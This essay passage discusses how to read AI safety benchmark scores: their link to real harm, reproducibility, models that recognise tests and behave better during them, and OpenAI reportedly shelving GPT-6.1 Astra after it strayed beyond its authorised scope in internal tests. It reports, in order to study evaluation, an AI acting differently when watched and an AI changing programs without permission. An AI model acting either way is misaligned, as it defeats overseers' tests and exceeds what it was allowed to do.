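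Comparing models' safety scores with the harm they cause would be difficult. If a model with 100 million users is involved in 40 serious incidents and one with 5 million users in five, the first has caused more harm but the second has the higher rate (1 per million users, against 0.4). The two may also have different kinds of users and different safeguards. Even after adjusting for these differences, a researcher would need about 30 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Until somebody does this work, the claim that a higher safety score means less harm is plausible for some tests but unproven for most. The weak link between medical exam scores and users' results is a reason not to assume it.

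Comparing versions of one model takes less evidence, since a fall from 94% to 80% is worth investigating whatever the test measures.

On the most modest reading, 94% is a test result. It means that the model refused 94 of every 100 requests on this list, under these instructions and according to this judge. An operationalist would say that "refusal" means nothing more. This reading requires only that the test give similar results when repeated, but even that is not guaranteed. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an older Stanford project that had used the same benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of them. It was 0.25 on the four that they dropped for format problems, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples first. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the figures are rough.

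Read this way, the score doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a model. A developer that cites the 94% as a reason to trust the model with the public is relying on one of the stronger readings.

### When a model recognises a test

All three readings are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

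Suppose model A breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested. Model B breaks the same rule in 10% of tasks in ordinary use, but it recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and never breaks the rule in those. B's measured rate is therefore 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. This is half of A's rate, even though B breaks the rule two and a half times as often in ordinary use.

For a realist, B's score mixes two attributes, its disposition to break the rule and its ability to spot a test. An instrumentalist can no longer use the score to predict how B will behave in use, because that prediction assumed that behaviour in the test carries over. Someone who treats the score only as a test result can still correctly say that B broke the rule 2% of the time. But B's recognition of the test is now one of the test's conditions, and repeating it with better-disguised tasks could give a very different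 figure.

Comparing safety tests with each other wouldn't reveal whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. A model that detects most safety tests will score well on them, and the agreement between the tests will look like convergent validity, or evidence that they measure the same thing. More capable models may also be better at detecting tests, which would strengthen the correlation between safety scores and capability even if those models were no safer.

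Evaluators can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, or compare test scores with behaviour in real conversations, as OpenAI did for sycophancy after launching GPT-5. Real conversations are the better check for common faults, but testing is meant to catch rare and serious faults before they appear in use.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests with all these weaknesses can still be good enough to act on. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters relayed this from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A model would leave its authorised scope if, for example, it was asked to repair one program and changed another without permission.

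A bad result like this is easier to interpret than a good one. Suppose a developer will accept one breach in 10,000 tasks and runs 500 tests. If the model met that standard, the chance of seeing three or more breaches would be about 1 in 50,000, so three breaches would be strong evidence that the model falls short and could justify holding it back. But if there were no breaches, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, sixty times the acceptable level, so 500 tests can't show that the model is safe to release.

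A model's ability to recognise tests is also less of a problem here. If a model tends to behave better when it detects a test, a failure during one is all the more worrying. The exception would be a model that behaves worse because it has detected that the setting is artificial and nothing in it is real. The tests may also be harsher than ordinary use, in which case the failure rate would overstate the danger.

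OpenAI didn't need a general measure of safety to decide to hold the model back. "Stays within its authorised scope" is narrower than "safe", and evaluators can check it by looking at what the model did. The company may have had other reasons for waiting, and outsiders can't easily judge internal tests. Still, the decision followed worrying test results, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI had launched a GPT-4o update based on good scores despite its testers' unease.
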